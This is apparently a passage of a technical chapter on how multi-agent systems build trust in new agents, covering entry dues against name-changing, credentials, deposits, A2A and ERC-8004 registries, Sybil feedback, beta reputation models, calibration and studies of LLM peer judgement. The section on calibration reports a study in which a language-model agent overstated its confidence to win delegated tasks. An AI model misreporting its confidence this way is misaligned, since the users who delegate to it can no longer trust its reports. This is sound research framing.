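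The model is a repeated game. In each period, the system pairs its players at random, and each player chooses whether to cooperate or defect. Two cooperators get 1 each, and two defectors get 0 each. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 2, and the cooperator gets −1. After each period, a fraction α of the players leave for good and new ones take their places. Everyone can see the past moves made under each name, but any player can take a new name at no cost.

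If names were permanent, players could cooperate with everyone except those who had cheated in the previous period. Cheating would bring no net gain, and nearly everyone would cooperate. If players can change names freely, a player can cheat, receive a payoff of 2, and return as a newcomer whom everyone treats well. Players could threaten to stop cooperating after any defection, but then one malicious player or one accidental defection would end cooperation for everyone.

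Friedman and Resnick's solution is for newcomers to "pay dues". When a newcomer meets a veteran in good standing, the newcomer cooperates and the veteran defects with some probability q. For a large population that makes few mistakes, the necessary q can be calculated by comparing the gain from cheating with the loss from starting again as a newcomer.

Cheating gains a player 1, whatever the other player does. A cheater is still in the game next period with probability 1 − α, and then has to play as a newcomer. A newcomer meets a veteran with probability 1 − α and then loses 2q on average, because the payoff falls from 1 to −1 whenever the veteran takes dues. A veteran meets a newcomer with probability α and then gains q on average. Being a newcomer rather than a veteran therefore lowers a player's expected payoff by 2q(1 − α) + qα, which is q(2 − α). Cheating brings no net gain when the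 expected loss, (1 − α)(2 − α)q, is at least 1, so the smallest sufficient q is 1/((1 − α)(2 − α)).

Dues are wasteful as well as unpleasant, since the pair receives 1 in total instead of 2. If a fraction α of players leave each period and veterans take dues in a fraction q of their meetings with newcomers, the average loss per player is α(1 − α)q per period. With the smallest sufficient q, each player's average payoff is 1 − α/(2 − α). For example, if a tenth of the players leave each period, veterans must take dues in about 58% of these meetings, and the average payoff falls from 1 to 0.95. Newcomers average about −0.05 in their first period, while veterans average about 1.06.

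Friedman and Resnick proved that no stable arrangement does noticeably better when the population is large, α is below 0.3, and mistakes are rare but do happen. A returning cheat looks the same as an honest newcomer, so any treatment that deters returning cheats also affects honest newcomers. Punishing newcomers only after a period in which somebody cheated would be fairer, but in a large population somebody makes a mistake in almost every period.

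The size of the loss depends on the chosen payoffs, and real communities do not publish a perfect record of everyone's conduct, but the reasoning still applies to the invoice team. Having no evidence about an agent is different from distrusting it. However, when agents can easily register under new names, a blank record is weak evidence against an agent, because an expelled supplier could return with one too. If 20 of every 100 new registrations came from expelled suppliers, the coordinator would be right to start all 100 with less trust, even though this would disadvantage the 80 honest suppliers.

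### Ways to admit a stranger

In *Inter-Agent Trust Models*, Hu and Rong (2025) compare the grounds on which agent protocols let one agent rely on another, including credentials, technical proofs, money at stake, limits on what an agent can do, and an agent's unsupported claims about itself. They argue from the protocols' designs, report no experiments, and disclose that they used ChatGPT to research the protocols. Their categories are still useful for comparing the checks a company might make on a new supplier.

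| Way in | What it establishes | What it costs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved list | A person has looked at this supplier and accepted it | Staff time, and good strangers who give up waiting | The supplier changes after approval, or the approver was wrong |
| Signed credential | An issuer confirms a stated fact, such as who owns the agent | An issuer that everyone accepts, and a way to withdraw credentials | The issuer is careless, the fact goes out of date, or a thief takes the key |
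| Proof of software | A particular program is running | Special hardware and extra computing | The program has faults, or an attacker breaks the hardware protection |
| Deposit | The supplier has money to lose | Tied-up capital, and someone to judge disputes | The gain exceeds the deposit, or nobody notices the offence |
| Entry fee | A new name is not free | Small suppliers stay away | Rich offenders pay again |
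| Probation | The agent does well on low-risk jobs | Slow starts and extra checking | The agent behaves well until a large job arrives |

A credential that identifies an agent does not show that the agent is competent or well disposed. If a business register confirms that supplier D owns agent 10, the coordinator knows whom to pay or sue, but not whether agent 10 can read a delivery record. Credentials about skill have a narrower version of this weakness. Hu and Rong warn that people may treat a certificate from one field as evidence of skill in another.

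Friedman and Resnick propose a credential that stops people from starting over under a new name, without revealing who they are. An intermediary checks each applicant's real identity and signs at most one name per applicant for each community. It signs without seeing the name, much as someone can sign a letter through a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper. Members treat anyone without a signed name badly, so an offender gains nothing by returning under an unsigned one. In the model, members then cooperate fully, apart from mistakes. The scheme needs an intermediary who can tell applicants apart, the authority that Douceur said designers could not avoid. For software agents, the limit has to apply to each owner, because one owner can start any number of programs.

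An agent can prove what software it runs by using a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that signs a statement about the program it has loaded. This catches a supplier that promises one program and runs a cheaper one. But agent 5 could prove that it runs the promised software and still misread every decimal comma. If the program calls a language model on another company's servers, the proof does not cover that model unless those servers provide their own proof. The proof also does not show that two agents have different owners, because one supplier can run ten copies of the same approved program.

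A deposit deters a supplier that cares only about money from committing a fraud if the deposit, multiplied by the chance of losing it, is more than the fraud would bring in. If auditors would catch the fraud one time in five, a deposit of €5,000 deters frauds worth less than €1,000. It does not deter someone who is willing to lose the money to do damage. Hu and Rong add that a party can spread its risk over many small identities, so the deposit should rise with what each identity can do.

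An entry fee works without anyone judging misconduct, because everyone pays it. In Friedman and Resnick's model, it can replace dues without waste, since the money only changes hands. But it is hard to set one fee for both rich and poor. In their example, players stay ten periods on average, and wealthy players value money at a hundredth of what poor players do. The fee must be at least 100 to offset what a wealthy player gains by cheating, but a poor player earns only about 10 from a lifetime of honest play and would never join. In the invoice team, a fee high enough to stop a multinational from discarding names would probably exclude a two-person firm with an excellent agent.

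Friedman and Resnick's analysis counts against probation. Starting newcomers on low-stakes work wastes value, whereas dues pass some of it to veterans. However, their model assumes that all players know how to cooperate and that reputation only gives them a reason to do it. The company does not know whether agent 10 can do the job, and trial invoices would help it find out, which is a benefit the model leaves out. The trial would provide information only about the cases it includes. The bribed agents 1 and 9 would pass any probation that did not include invoices from the vendor who pays them.

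Hu and Rong conclude that no single mechanism is enough and recommend requiring stronger evidence for actions that could do more harm. For agent 10, the company could confirm that supplier D owns it and take the €5,000 deposit. It could then let the agent release up to €1,000 in payments that nobody has audited yet, and send copies of its first invoices to an agent from another supplier. The €1,000 limit is more useful as starting trust than a score, because the company knows how much it could lose if it has misjudged the agent. The coordinator can later use audit records to revise the limit.

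### Agent identity in 2026

Public networks of agents have no company to run these checks. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks* that participants in these networks share no identity provider, and that an agent may be unable to verify who another agent is or what it can do. Developers have tried to solve this mainly with signed descriptions and public registries.

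Google introduced the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which lets agents from different organisations find and call each other. Each agent publishes an Agent Card, a file that lists its name, its skills and the addresses at which others can reach it. The card alone does not prove that this information is correct. Version 1.0 of the protocol allows publishers to sign cards. The Agentic AI Foundation explains that software puts the contents into a standard form before signing, so any later change makes the signature invalid. According to the documentation for AG2, a framework for building agents, signing matters because someone who alters a card can send calls to another host or remove a login requirement. Because the signature travels with the card, it can reveal changes made in a registry or a stored copy before the card is sent, which an encrypted connection cannot.

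Under the A2A specification, publishers may sign their agent cards, and clients should verify any signature they find, according to *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway*. Each operator must still decide which signers to accept and what to do when a signer withdraws a key. Lumar's *A2A agent card*, a guide to checking cards for errors, accepts unsigned cards. Google Cloud's *AgentCard*, a shortened version for one of Google's own products, has fields for the name, description, interfaces, version and skills, but none for a signature. The Agentic AI Foundation reports that two A2A development kits include signing functions. These make it easy for developers to sign cards, but their inclusion doesn't show that developers do so. In February 2026, the IETF's *Agent-SD-JWT* still listed the lack of cryptographic identity checks as a weakness of current A2A implementations. That document was a working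 draft, not an agreed standard, and it expired on 1 September.

De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025) proposed public registries on the Ethereum blockchain in *ERC-8004*, a draft standard. An identity registry gives each agent a permanent number and a link to its description. Two other registries hold clients' feedback and the results of independent checks. Anyone may register. In a later text, Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, the proposers concede that Sybil attacks can still inflate the reputation of fake agents and that the registry cannot guarantee that an agent's advertised capabilities work or are harmless.

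The registries went into use on 29 January 2026. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every identity and feedback record on three blockchains up to 13 May and found 173,473 registered agents. Only about 7% had both a valid description and at least one declared service (3% on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base). Nobody had yet deployed the registry for independent checks on the main networks. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) cites a study by Mafrur and Khusumanegara that also found many registrations and little activity.

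In the later text of the proposal, an agent must authorise each client before the client can leave feedback. The contracts that Xiong and colleagues studied lack this step and accept feedback from anyone except the agent's registered owner and operators. An owner can get round this restriction by opening another account, and a rating on Base costs about a quarter of a cent. To estimate how many reviewers were Sybils, the researchers traced each reviewer's account to the account that first funded it and flagged reviewers with a common source. They flagged 73.5% of reviewers on Ethereum, 59.2% on BNB Smart Chain and 90.6% on Base. Without the flagged reviewers, 86.8% of the rated agents on Base had no feedback left.

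The flagged share could be too high, because accounts with different owners can share a source of funds, as when unrelated people receive their first money from the same exchange. A careful attacker could also escape the test by funding each account separately. Even if the test is inaccurate, the low price of a rating is reason enough not to admit an agent on its ERC-8004 reputation alone.

*Agent-to-Agent Finance* recommends that an agent's identity connect its operator, address, software version, payment authority, permitted tasks and past behaviour. An ERC-8004 identity is a token that its owner can transfer, which can break that connection. A supplier could build a good record and then sell the identity, so a coordinator should treat an identity with a new owner as a newcomer. *ERC-8259*, another draft for an agent registry, addresses how hard it is to get a new identity. Its options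 include attestation by another party and collateral that an agent would lose by misbehaving, so it also leaves open the choice between a deposit and an authority.

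## Updating trust from direct experience

Agent 10 has joined the invoice team with a limit of €1,000 and no track record. Over the following weeks, auditors check some of its verdicts, and the coordinator must use their findings to decide how to handle the next invoice. The coordinator defines success, records the outcome of each job, updates its estimate of how often the agent succeeds, and relies on the agent if the estimate is above a threshold.

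### Deciding what counts as success

A poor definition of success can make a useless agent look reliable. Agent 8 approves every invoice without opening it, but if the coordinator counts all correct verdicts, it still has 95 successes in 100 because only five of the invoices are bad. It has no successes if the coordinator counts only verdicts on bad invoices. An agent that held every invoice would get a perfect score on that count, so the coordinator also needs a separate count for invoices that are in order.

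The choice of invoices to audit can also distort the record. Vendors complain when the company wrongly withholds a payment, but rarely when it pays them twice. A record built from complaints would therefore make agents that approve too many invoices look more reliable than they are. Auditing a random sample avoids this, although the auditors will spend most of their time on invoices without errors.

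### The beta model

In *The Beta Reputation System*, Jøsang and Ismail (2002) proposed a simple way to turn such a record into an estimate. They designed it for online markets, where it pools ratings from many traders, but it works just as well on one trustor's own records.

The model assumes that an agent succeeds on every job with the same unknown probability p. Before the first job, the coordinator spreads its belief over the possible values of p in proportion to pᵃ⁻¹(1 − p)ᵇ⁻¹, which is a beta distribution. The probability of a particular sequence of r successes and s failures is pʳ(1 − p)ˢ. Multiplying the two gives another beta distribution, with r + a in place of a and s + b in place of b. Its mean is the agent's expected reliability:

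(r + a)/(r + s + a + b)

The prior counts a and b therefore act as successes and failures recorded before the first job. Jøsang and Ismail set both to 1, which makes every value of p equally likely at the start and gives a newcomer an expected reliability of 0.5. They also allow fractional counts, so the coordinator could record a correct but late verdict as half a success and half a failure.

Suppose agent 10 gets its first eight invoices right and the next two wrong. With the neutral prior (1, 1), its expected reliability is 9/12, or 0.75. A company that has found that most agents behave as expected might instead choose the prior (9, 1), which starts newcomers at 0.9 and gives that value the weight of ten outcomes. The same eight successes and two failures then give an estimate of 17/20, or 0.85.

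### When reliance pays

Suppose the company gains 1 when it relies on a right verdict and loses 4 when it relies on a wrong one. If p is the probability that the verdict is right, the expected gain from relying on it is p − 4(1 − p), or 5p − 4, which is positive when p is above 0.8. Given the same record, the coordinator should stop relying on agent 10 if it started with the neutral prior, but continue if it started with the prior (9, 1).

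Under the prior (9, 1), a form of trust by default, agent 10 would work unchecked from its first invoice, whereas under the neutral prior it would first need four successes in a row. The choice of prior matters less as outcomes accumulate. After 80 successes and 20 failures, the estimate is 0.809 under (9, 1) and 0.794 under the neutral prior. These are still on opposite sides of the threshold, but so close to it that the wrong decision would do very little harm.

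If a right verdict gains G and a wrong one loses L, the threshold is L/(G + L). This assumes that the company loses nothing by not relying on the agent. In an example from Jøsang's *Trust and Reputation Systems* (2007), a person in a fire drill refuses to climb down from a third-floor window on a rope that looks old. In a real fire, the same person uses the rope, although it is no less likely to break, because staying is more dangerous. Similarly, if holding an invoice costs the company a late fee of 0.5, relying on agent 10 only needs an expected value above −0.5. The threshold falls to 0.7, and the company can rely on the agent under either prior.

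Higher stakes raise the threshold. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) notes that an agent with a high overall reputation may still fall short of what a high-stakes task requires. If the loss from a wrong verdict is 20 instead of 4, the threshold rises to 20/21, or about 0.952. A newcomer with the neutral prior would then need twenty successes in a row.

### Keeping ignorance apart from distrust

An expected reliability of 0.5 can mean that the coordinator knows nothing about an agent or that it has seen the agent fail half the time. Subjective logic, which Jøsang explains in *Belief Calculus*, keeps these cases apart by replacing the single number with three that add up to 1:

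- belief = r/(r + s + 2)
- disbelief = s/(r + s + 2)
- uncertainty = 2/(r + s + 2)

A fourth number, the base rate, is the reliability the trustor expects before it has any evidence. Expected reliability is belief plus the product of the base rate and uncertainty. With a base rate of 0.5, this equals the beta estimate with a neutral prior.

| Agent | Successes, failures | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty | Expected reliability |
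|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 10 on its first morning | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| An agent that is right half the time | 50, 50 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.50 |
| Agent 7 on bad invoices | 28, 12 | 0.67 | 0.29 | 0.05 | 0.69 |
| Agent 10 after ten invoices | 8, 2 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.75 |

*Flow-based reputation with uncertainty* (2014) calls the difference between balanced evidence and complete uncertainty fundamental. If trust is a single score, agent 7, which let 12 of 40 bad invoices through, looks better than agent 10, which has no record yet. But the chance that agent 7's true success rate is above 0.8 is only about 5%, compared with 20% for agent 10. Agent 7 would need 24 more successes in a row to raise its estimated success rate above 0.8, while agent 10 would need only four, so trial jobs are more useful for agent 10.

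Uncertainty about reliability matters less when the coordinator is deciding on a single invoice and cannot gather more evidence. The expected gain then depends only on expected reliability, unless the company is risk-averse.

Designers of language-model experiments often fail to distinguish between having little evidence about a participant and having mixed evidence. In *When Agents Lie* (2026), models play a repeated game and rate each other from 1 to 5 after every round, with 3 meaning "uncertain". An example in the instructions gives a 3 both to players without any assessment and to one that "seems cooperative" after a few rounds. A player that kept half its promises over many rounds might also get a 3.

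In Jøsang's formulas, the base rate always counts as much as two outcomes. A base rate of 0.9 would give agent 10 an estimate of 0.82 after its ten invoices, compared with 0.85 from the prior (9, 1). A designer therefore has to choose both a starting expectation and how much weight to give it.

### When behaviour changes

As ElSalamouny et al. (2009) point out, the beta model assumes that a participant's success probability never changes, so the order of outcomes doesn't affect the estimate. Two mistakes followed by eight correct verdicts give the same estimate as eight correct verdicts followed by two mistakes, although in the second case the participant may have just stopped working properly.

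Jøsang and Ismail add a forgetting factor to give recent outcomes more weight. With a factor of 0.9, the latest outcome counts fully, the one before it counts 0.9, the one before that 0.81, and so on. Agent 10's two recent failures then weigh a total of 1.9, and its eight earlier successes weigh a total of 4.61. With the neutral prior, the estimate is (4.61 + 1)/(6.51 + 2), or 0.66. If the failures had come first, the estimate would be 0.79.

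| What the coordinator discounts | Prior (1, 1) | Prior (9, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Older outcomes | 0.66 | 0.82 |
| Older outcomes and the prior | 0.69 | 0.78 |

The last row applies if the programmer stores the prior as if it were a set of old outcomes, so that it fades as they do. With the prior (9, 1), this choice alone moves agent 10 below the threshold of 0.8.

Forgetting also limits how much trust an agent can earn. With a factor of 0.9, the total weight of past outcomes never exceeds 10, so even a perfect record cannot raise the neutral estimate above 11/12, or about 0.917. No agent could qualify for the invoices that require 0.952. A factor of 0.99 raises the limit to 0.990 but makes the coordinator slower to react to failures. After a long perfect record, an agent falls below 0.8 after two consecutive failures with a factor of 0.9, but only after 22 with a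 factor of 0.99.

The best factor depends on how often agents change, which the company has to learn from its own records. The company can sometimes do better than a fixed factor. For example, if supplier B announces a software update, the coordinator can give the old outcomes much less weight from that day, without waiting for new failures.

Some failures also show before a job is finished. Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Rapid and Continuous Trust Evaluation for Effective Task Collaboration Through Siamese Model*, had a phone send 200 small programs to a server to run. At regular intervals, their system compared the server's connection, computing resources and progress with measurements taken when it was working well. If they differed too much, the system ended the job. This can catch an overloaded machine early. But the server reports its own resources, so a dishonest one could keep reporting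 normal values.

### Different tasks and higher stakes

A single estimate also hides differences between tasks. Suppose agent 10's eight successes were all on typed invoices and its two failures on photographed ones. With a neutral prior for each, its expected reliability is 0.9 on typed invoices and 0.25 on photographed ones. The coordinator should keep sending it typed invoices, even though the combined estimate of 0.75 is below the threshold. Splitting the record leaves less evidence for each task, so it is worth doing only where there is reason to expect a difference.

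An agent may also decline a task it is able to do. In *Modelling Artificial Trust for Effective Human-AI Teamwork*, Centeio Jorge (2026) studied how machines should judge human teammates. She found that people often chose tasks by weighing rewards against effort and time, and she recommends asking them about their competence and willingness separately. The coordinator could similarly record refused and abandoned jobs separately from wrong verdicts, since a supplier that refuses difficult invoices may want a higher fee, while one that gets them wrong needs better software.

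An agent that waits for a large opportunity to cheat is harder to learn about from experience. Jøsang and Ismail describe three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had good ratings, both from rating each other and from earlier honest sales. The buyer became suspicious just before paying.

Jøsang and Ismail suggest giving more weight to feedback on valuable transactions. Suppose an agent has correctly checked 40 invoices of €50 each. If every verdict counts equally, its expected reliability is 41/42, or 0.98. If each €1,000 of invoices counts as one outcome, the 40 successes count as only 2, and the estimate is 0.75. The agent would not yet qualify to check a large invoice. However, one correct verdict on a €40,000 invoice would count as 40 successes. A limit on the weight of any single outcome would prevent that.

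Even with weights, small jobs provide little evidence about a supplier that behaves well only while honesty is more profitable. Suppose the supplier expects €2,000 in future profit from its contract. It would be foolish to risk the contract for a €500 fraud, but it might do so for €50,000. An honest supplier and one waiting for a larger fraud would both behave well on small invoices. The coordinator therefore needs to consider how much the supplier could have gained by cheating on past jobs, and to rely on its record only for jobs where the potential gain is similar.

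### Measuring calibration

To check whether its trust is calibrated, the coordinator records the agent's estimated chance of success before each job and the outcome afterward. It then groups jobs with similar estimates. If its trust is calibrated, agents will succeed in about 90% of the jobs with estimates near 0.9.

Suppose that the coordinator predicted a 0.9 chance of success on each of 50 jobs, and the agents succeeded on 39, or 78%. On another 50 it predicted 0.5, and they succeeded on 25. The second prediction matched the results, but the coordinator trusted the agents too much on the first 50 jobs. Chance is an unlikely explanation, since 39 successes is nearly three standard deviations below the expected 45. If each success gains 1 and each failure loses 4, relying on the agents for those jobs gained 39 and lost 44, a net loss of 5.

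The Brier score is the average of (q − o)² over all predictions, where q is the predicted probability of success and o is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Lower scores are better. If an agent's true success probability is p, the expected score is lowest when q = p, so the coordinator cannot improve it by exaggerating.

In this example, the score is 0.218. Changing the prediction for the first group from 0.9 to 0.78 lowers it to 0.211. Predicting 0.64 for every job would match the overall success rate exactly but worsen the score to 0.230, because it wouldn't distinguish better agents from worse ones. A coordinator therefore needs both the comparison by groups and the score.

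The coordinator only learns about agents it continues to use, so if it trusts an agent too little, the error can go uncorrected. Occasional trial jobs for agents below the threshold would help correct this. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends judging trust by whether users delegate, verify and intervene appropriately, rather than by their approval alone. In the invoice team, this means also counting the good verdicts that the coordinator unnecessarily sent for a second opinion.

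An agent can also state how confident it is in each verdict. The coordinator can score these statements in the same way, and should not accept them without checking. In *The Confidence Game* (2026), a language-model agent had access to calibrated confidence scores and earned a fee when the user delegated a task to it. It often claimed high confidence when its real confidence was low. When the theory predicted that it would always bluff, it bluffed about 72% of the time. It held back partly because it overestimated how much a failed bluff would hurt its reputation, so a better-informed agent might bluff more.

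### How language models judge their peers

By default, a language-model agent judges other agents from whatever is in its instructions and conversation. It calculates a beta estimate only if someone programs it to.

*Trust Between AI Agents* (2026) measured trust by how often an agent spent part of a limited budget on checking a teammate's work. The teammate followed a script, so the researchers controlled its record. They tested six models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. After a reliable record, the four more capable models checked about 60–85% less than they did without any history. They checked more again after a later failure. The smaller models, especially Gemini 2.5 Flash, adjusted their checking little or not at all. The changes were in a sensible direction, but a fall in checking is calibrated only if it fits the teammate's actual failure rate and how serious an error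 would be.

In *Epistemic Context Learning*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) examined whether models use a peer's record when choosing an answer. In their first experiments, a small model saw a question, two peers' answers, and five earlier rounds of questions and answers. One peer was always right and the other always wrong. The researchers rewarded the model for right answers during training, then swapped the peers' behaviour on the test question. A model that relied on the record should have done much worse. But when Qwen 2.5-3B could read the peers' reasoning, its accuracy on mathematics questions fell only from 86.5% to 81.1%. It had apparently learned to judge the new answers and mostly ignore the history. When both peers were wrong, its accuracy fell to 48.7%.

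Zhou and colleagues then split the task into two stages. In the first, the model receives only the history and writes a profile of its peers. In one version, it names the most trustworthy peer. In the second stage, it receives the profile, the new question and the peers' new answers, but not the history. The researchers also gave two small models, but not the larger ones, extra training. In the version where the model names a peer, this training rewarded naming the right one.

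One test used four peers running on the same model. One peer always argued for the right answer and the other three for wrong ones. The table gives accuracy on 90 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, for the version that names a peer. The models saw their peers' answers without the reasoning.

| Model | No peers | Peers' answers, no history | Peers' answers and profile | Same, but the trusted peer is now wrong |
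|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 80.0% | 83.3% | 87.8% | 77.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 80.0% | 84.4% | 87.8% | 78.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 85.6% | 84.4% | 97.8% | 66.7% |

Gemini 3 Flash made the best use of the record and lost the most when the trusted peer failed. By these figures, the profile would still help it unless the trusted peer was wrong on more than about 43% of questions. That is reassuring if the errors are accidental, but a hostile peer could save its wrong answers for the questions that matter most. Zhou and colleagues warn about relying too much on peers that later fail or come under someone else's control.

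They also tested the case where all the peers are wrong, using 40 difficult science questions from GPQA. Gemini 3 Flash scored 72.5% without the history and 35.0% with the profile. When the second stage also included the model's own independent answer, the score rose to 55.0%. It therefore seems wise to have an agent work out its own answer and have it available when reading its peers' answers.

The gains are less certain than the best results suggest. With the profile, GPT-5-mini answered three more questions correctly out of 90. Results were mixed in a more natural test with one strong peer and three weaker ones. Gemini 3 Pro's score on MMLU-Pro fell from 87.8% to 85.6% when it used a profile. Zhou and colleagues suspect that the strong peer, Gemini 3 Flash, had too little knowledge that the other Gemini models lacked.

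The history in these experiments also differs from an audit record because it does not show which past answers were right, so the model has to judge them itself. On GPQA, the three larger models tested identified the reliable peer at least 85% of the time, but the two small ones did so only 40–52.5% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. The task was also easier than most real comparisons, because one peer was always right and the other three were always wrong. Five rounds would rarely separate agents with success rates of 0.9 and 0.8, which would get all five answers right 59% and 33% of the time, respectively.

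When a model cannot judge an answer, agreement among its peers may sway it. In Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, people compared the lengths of lines after hearing a group agree on a wrong answer, and they went along with the group 32% of the time. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) ran a similar test on twelve language models. The six that could solve the tasks at least 70% of the time on their own conformed in 10.4% of cases. Each model tended to conform most on the tasks that were hardest for the other models.

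Some deference to the group is reasonable, since the group's answer is useful evidence for an agent that doesn't know the answer itself. But models often make the same mistakes, so five agreeing agents may provide little more evidence than one. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) suggests comparing how often agents criticise work when alone and when in a group. It also warns that results from simulations may not hold where agents have competing goals and real stakes.

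Conformity could also corrupt the trust record if a language model judges the answers. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) notes that earlier studies mostly looked at how peers influence an agent's answer, and examines whether peers also influence a judge's rating of an unchanged answer. A cautious designer would show the judge the invoice and the verdict, but not other agents' opinions of the verdict.

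Other researchers have used the trust game from economics. A sender gives some of its money to a receiver, the experimenter multiplies the amount, and the receiver decides how much to return. In *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning* (2025), the older models ChatGPT-4, Claude and Bard returned 23–32%, while people returned 17%. In the repeated game, only Claude in its default mode built trust early as people did, by sending over 60%.

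These amounts are a rough measure of trust, since a sender may also give money out of generosity, without expecting any back. In *Building and Measuring Trust between Large Language Models* (2025), senders mostly gave nothing, everything or a simple fraction, which suggests a rule of thumb more than a finely graded estimate. The paper calls for studies of more significant economic cooperation between agents. *Reasoning and the Trusting Behavior of DeepSeek and GPT* (2025) uses a better design for studying how trust changes. The sender plays ten rounds against a receiver that follows fixed rules, and learns the average amount the receiver has returned, so the researchers can compare the sender's choices with the receiver's actual behavior.

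Trust games may also help find a model's starting assumptions. *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games* (2026) runs a chain of games whose results converge to the model's prior beliefs about trustworthiness. A designer could compare these beliefs with the success rates of real agents before letting the model decide which agents to rely on.

Ordinary code can also do the arithmetic. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026), language-model agents negotiate repeatedly. After each negotiation, a model counts the positive and negative events in the transcript, and a program calculates trust using the beta formula with a neutral prior and a forgetting factor. Each negotiation has the same total weight regardless of how many events the model reports, so a long list of minor complaints cannot overwhelm the record. The model can still misread an event,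 but people can check its counts against the transcript, which they could not do with an unexplained score.

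## Using reports from other participants

After ten audited invoices, the coordinator estimates agent 10's reliability at 0.75, just below the threshold of 0.8. More audits would take weeks. But if supplier D has other customers, one of them, such as a hospital, might report that agent 10 got 45 of its last 50 invoices right. If the coordinator added those counts to its own, its estimate would rise to 54/62, or 0.87, and it would start relying on the agent.

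A reputation is an estimate of an agent's trustworthiness built from many participants' reports. It can save a trustor from having to test the agent at length, but a reporter may be mistaken, biased or colluding with the agent.

### When a report is worth having

*TRAVOS* (Teacy, Patel and colleagues, 2006) proposes that a trustor should ask others only when it has too little evidence of its own. The method adds a measure of confidence to the beta estimate, namely the probability that the agent's true success rate lies within a chosen margin of the estimate. With a margin of 0.1, the coordinator's confidence in its estimate for agent 10 is only 58%. After 80 successes and 20 failures, it would be about 99%. A company that required 95% would ask for reports only in the first case. In the second, a true report would add little, and a false one could still do harm.

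This rule doesn't account for the decision the coordinator has to make. If a wrong verdict did as much harm as a right one did good, the threshold would be 0.5, and agent 10's success rate has about a 97% probability of being above that. A report would then be very unlikely to change the decision, even though confidence is low. Reports are most useful when the estimate is uncertain and close to the threshold.

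According to Teacy and colleagues, simply adding the hospital's counts makes sense if the agent behaves the same way towards everyone and the reporter tells the truth. They also assume that everyone means the same thing by success. Agent 10 could fail the first condition innocently if the hospital sends it only typed invoices. Supplier D might also give the hospital better service because the hospital is a bigger customer.

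The reports must also rest on separate evidence. Suppose five agents review the same ten verdicts by agent 10, and each reports eight successes and two failures. Adding up the reports gives 40 successes and 10 failures, and confidence rises from 58% to above 90%, although there are still only ten verdicts. Asking reporters which verdicts they are describing would prevent this.

### How TRAVOS discounts a report

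Some methods are meant to filter out liars by ignoring reports far from the average. This works only if most reporters are honest. Teacy and colleagues point out that before any honest participant has dealt with an agent, the only participants with anything to report are those with a reason to lie. TRAVOS instead compares each reporter's past reports with what the trustor later experienced.

Suppose the hospital's report implies a reliability of 46/52, or 0.88. TRAVOS divides the scale from 0 to 1 into five equal intervals, and this report falls in the top one, from 0.8 to 1. The coordinator looks up every earlier job for which the hospital gave a report in that interval and counts how many succeeded. It uses these counts to form another beta distribution. The share of that distribution above 0.8 is the hospital's estimated accuracy, ρ. If ten such jobs had all succeeded, ρ would be 0.91.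 If the coordinator has no history with the hospital, all values are equally likely and ρ is 0.2.

TRAVOS then moves the report towards complete ignorance. It represents the report as a beta distribution and shifts its mean and standard deviation towards those of the uniform distribution:

adjusted mean = 0.5 + ρ(reported mean − 0.5)

adjusted standard deviation = 0.289 + ρ(reported standard deviation − 0.289)

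Finally, it converts the result back into counts of successes and failures, which the coordinator adds to its own. The table shows how much weight the hospital's report would then have, and what would happen if the hospital multiplied its figures by ten to gain influence.

| Accuracy of the hospital (ρ) | Weight of "45 right, 5 wrong" | Agent 10's new estimate | Weight of "450 right, 50 wrong" |
|---|---|---|---|
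| 1 | 50 outcomes | 0.87 | 500 outcomes |
| 0.9 | 24.9 | 0.83 | 69.3 |
| 0.5 | 4.7 | 0.76 | 6.2 |
| 0.2 (no history) | 1.2 | 0.75 | 1.5 |

Inflating the numbers in a report has little effect unless the reporter is almost certainly accurate. However, discounting reports by the reporter's accuracy also severely weakens honest ones. An honest report loses half its weight when the reporter's accuracy is 0.9, and a stranger's praise has almost no effect.

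Each interval has its own record, which makes it harder for a reporter to use true reports about bad agents to make lies about a good one believable. But a patient liar can build up a record of accurate praise and then use it to make one false report believable. False criticism is also harder to detect than false praise. If the hospital calls a good agent unreliable and the coordinator avoids that agent, no outcome will contradict the report. Occasional trial jobs help, as they do when the coordinator's own estimate is too low.

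Teacy and colleagues compared TRAVOS with a version of Jøsang and Ismail's beta reputation system that discards outlying reports. Their simulated market had 20 reporters and 101 providers, whose success rates ran from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. Accurate reporters passed on their counts, noisy ones added random errors, and liars inverted the estimate, so that 0.9 became 0.1. A trustor with no experience of the providers estimated all their success rates, and the researchers averaged the errors over 50 runs.

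When half or all of the reporters lied, TRAVOS's average error was never larger than the beta system's, and it shrank as the trustor gained experience with the reporters. The beta system did not learn from that experience, so its error stayed the same. When all the reporters lied, both systems had a larger average error than the 0.25 a trustor would get by guessing 0.5 for every provider. The beta system did slightly better than TRAVOS when all reporters were noisy and the trustor had fewer than ten past interactions with each. Random errors tend to cancel out, so identifying who made them helped less.

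In another test, the trustor also had its own experience of the providers. When half the reporters lied and the trustor had only ten past interactions with each reporter, using their reports temporarily made its estimates worse than ignoring them. The problem disappeared with 20 interactions. A small company may not have that many interactions with any reporter, so it might do better to run a few more trials of the providers itself.

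The simulated liars were fairly easy to defend against, since they lied every time and in the same way. A trustor could even learn from such reports by reversing them, but TRAVOS only discounts them. TRAVOS also assumes that providers never change, so a reporter who accurately praised a provider before a bad software update would look like a liar.

### Giving reporters a reason to be honest

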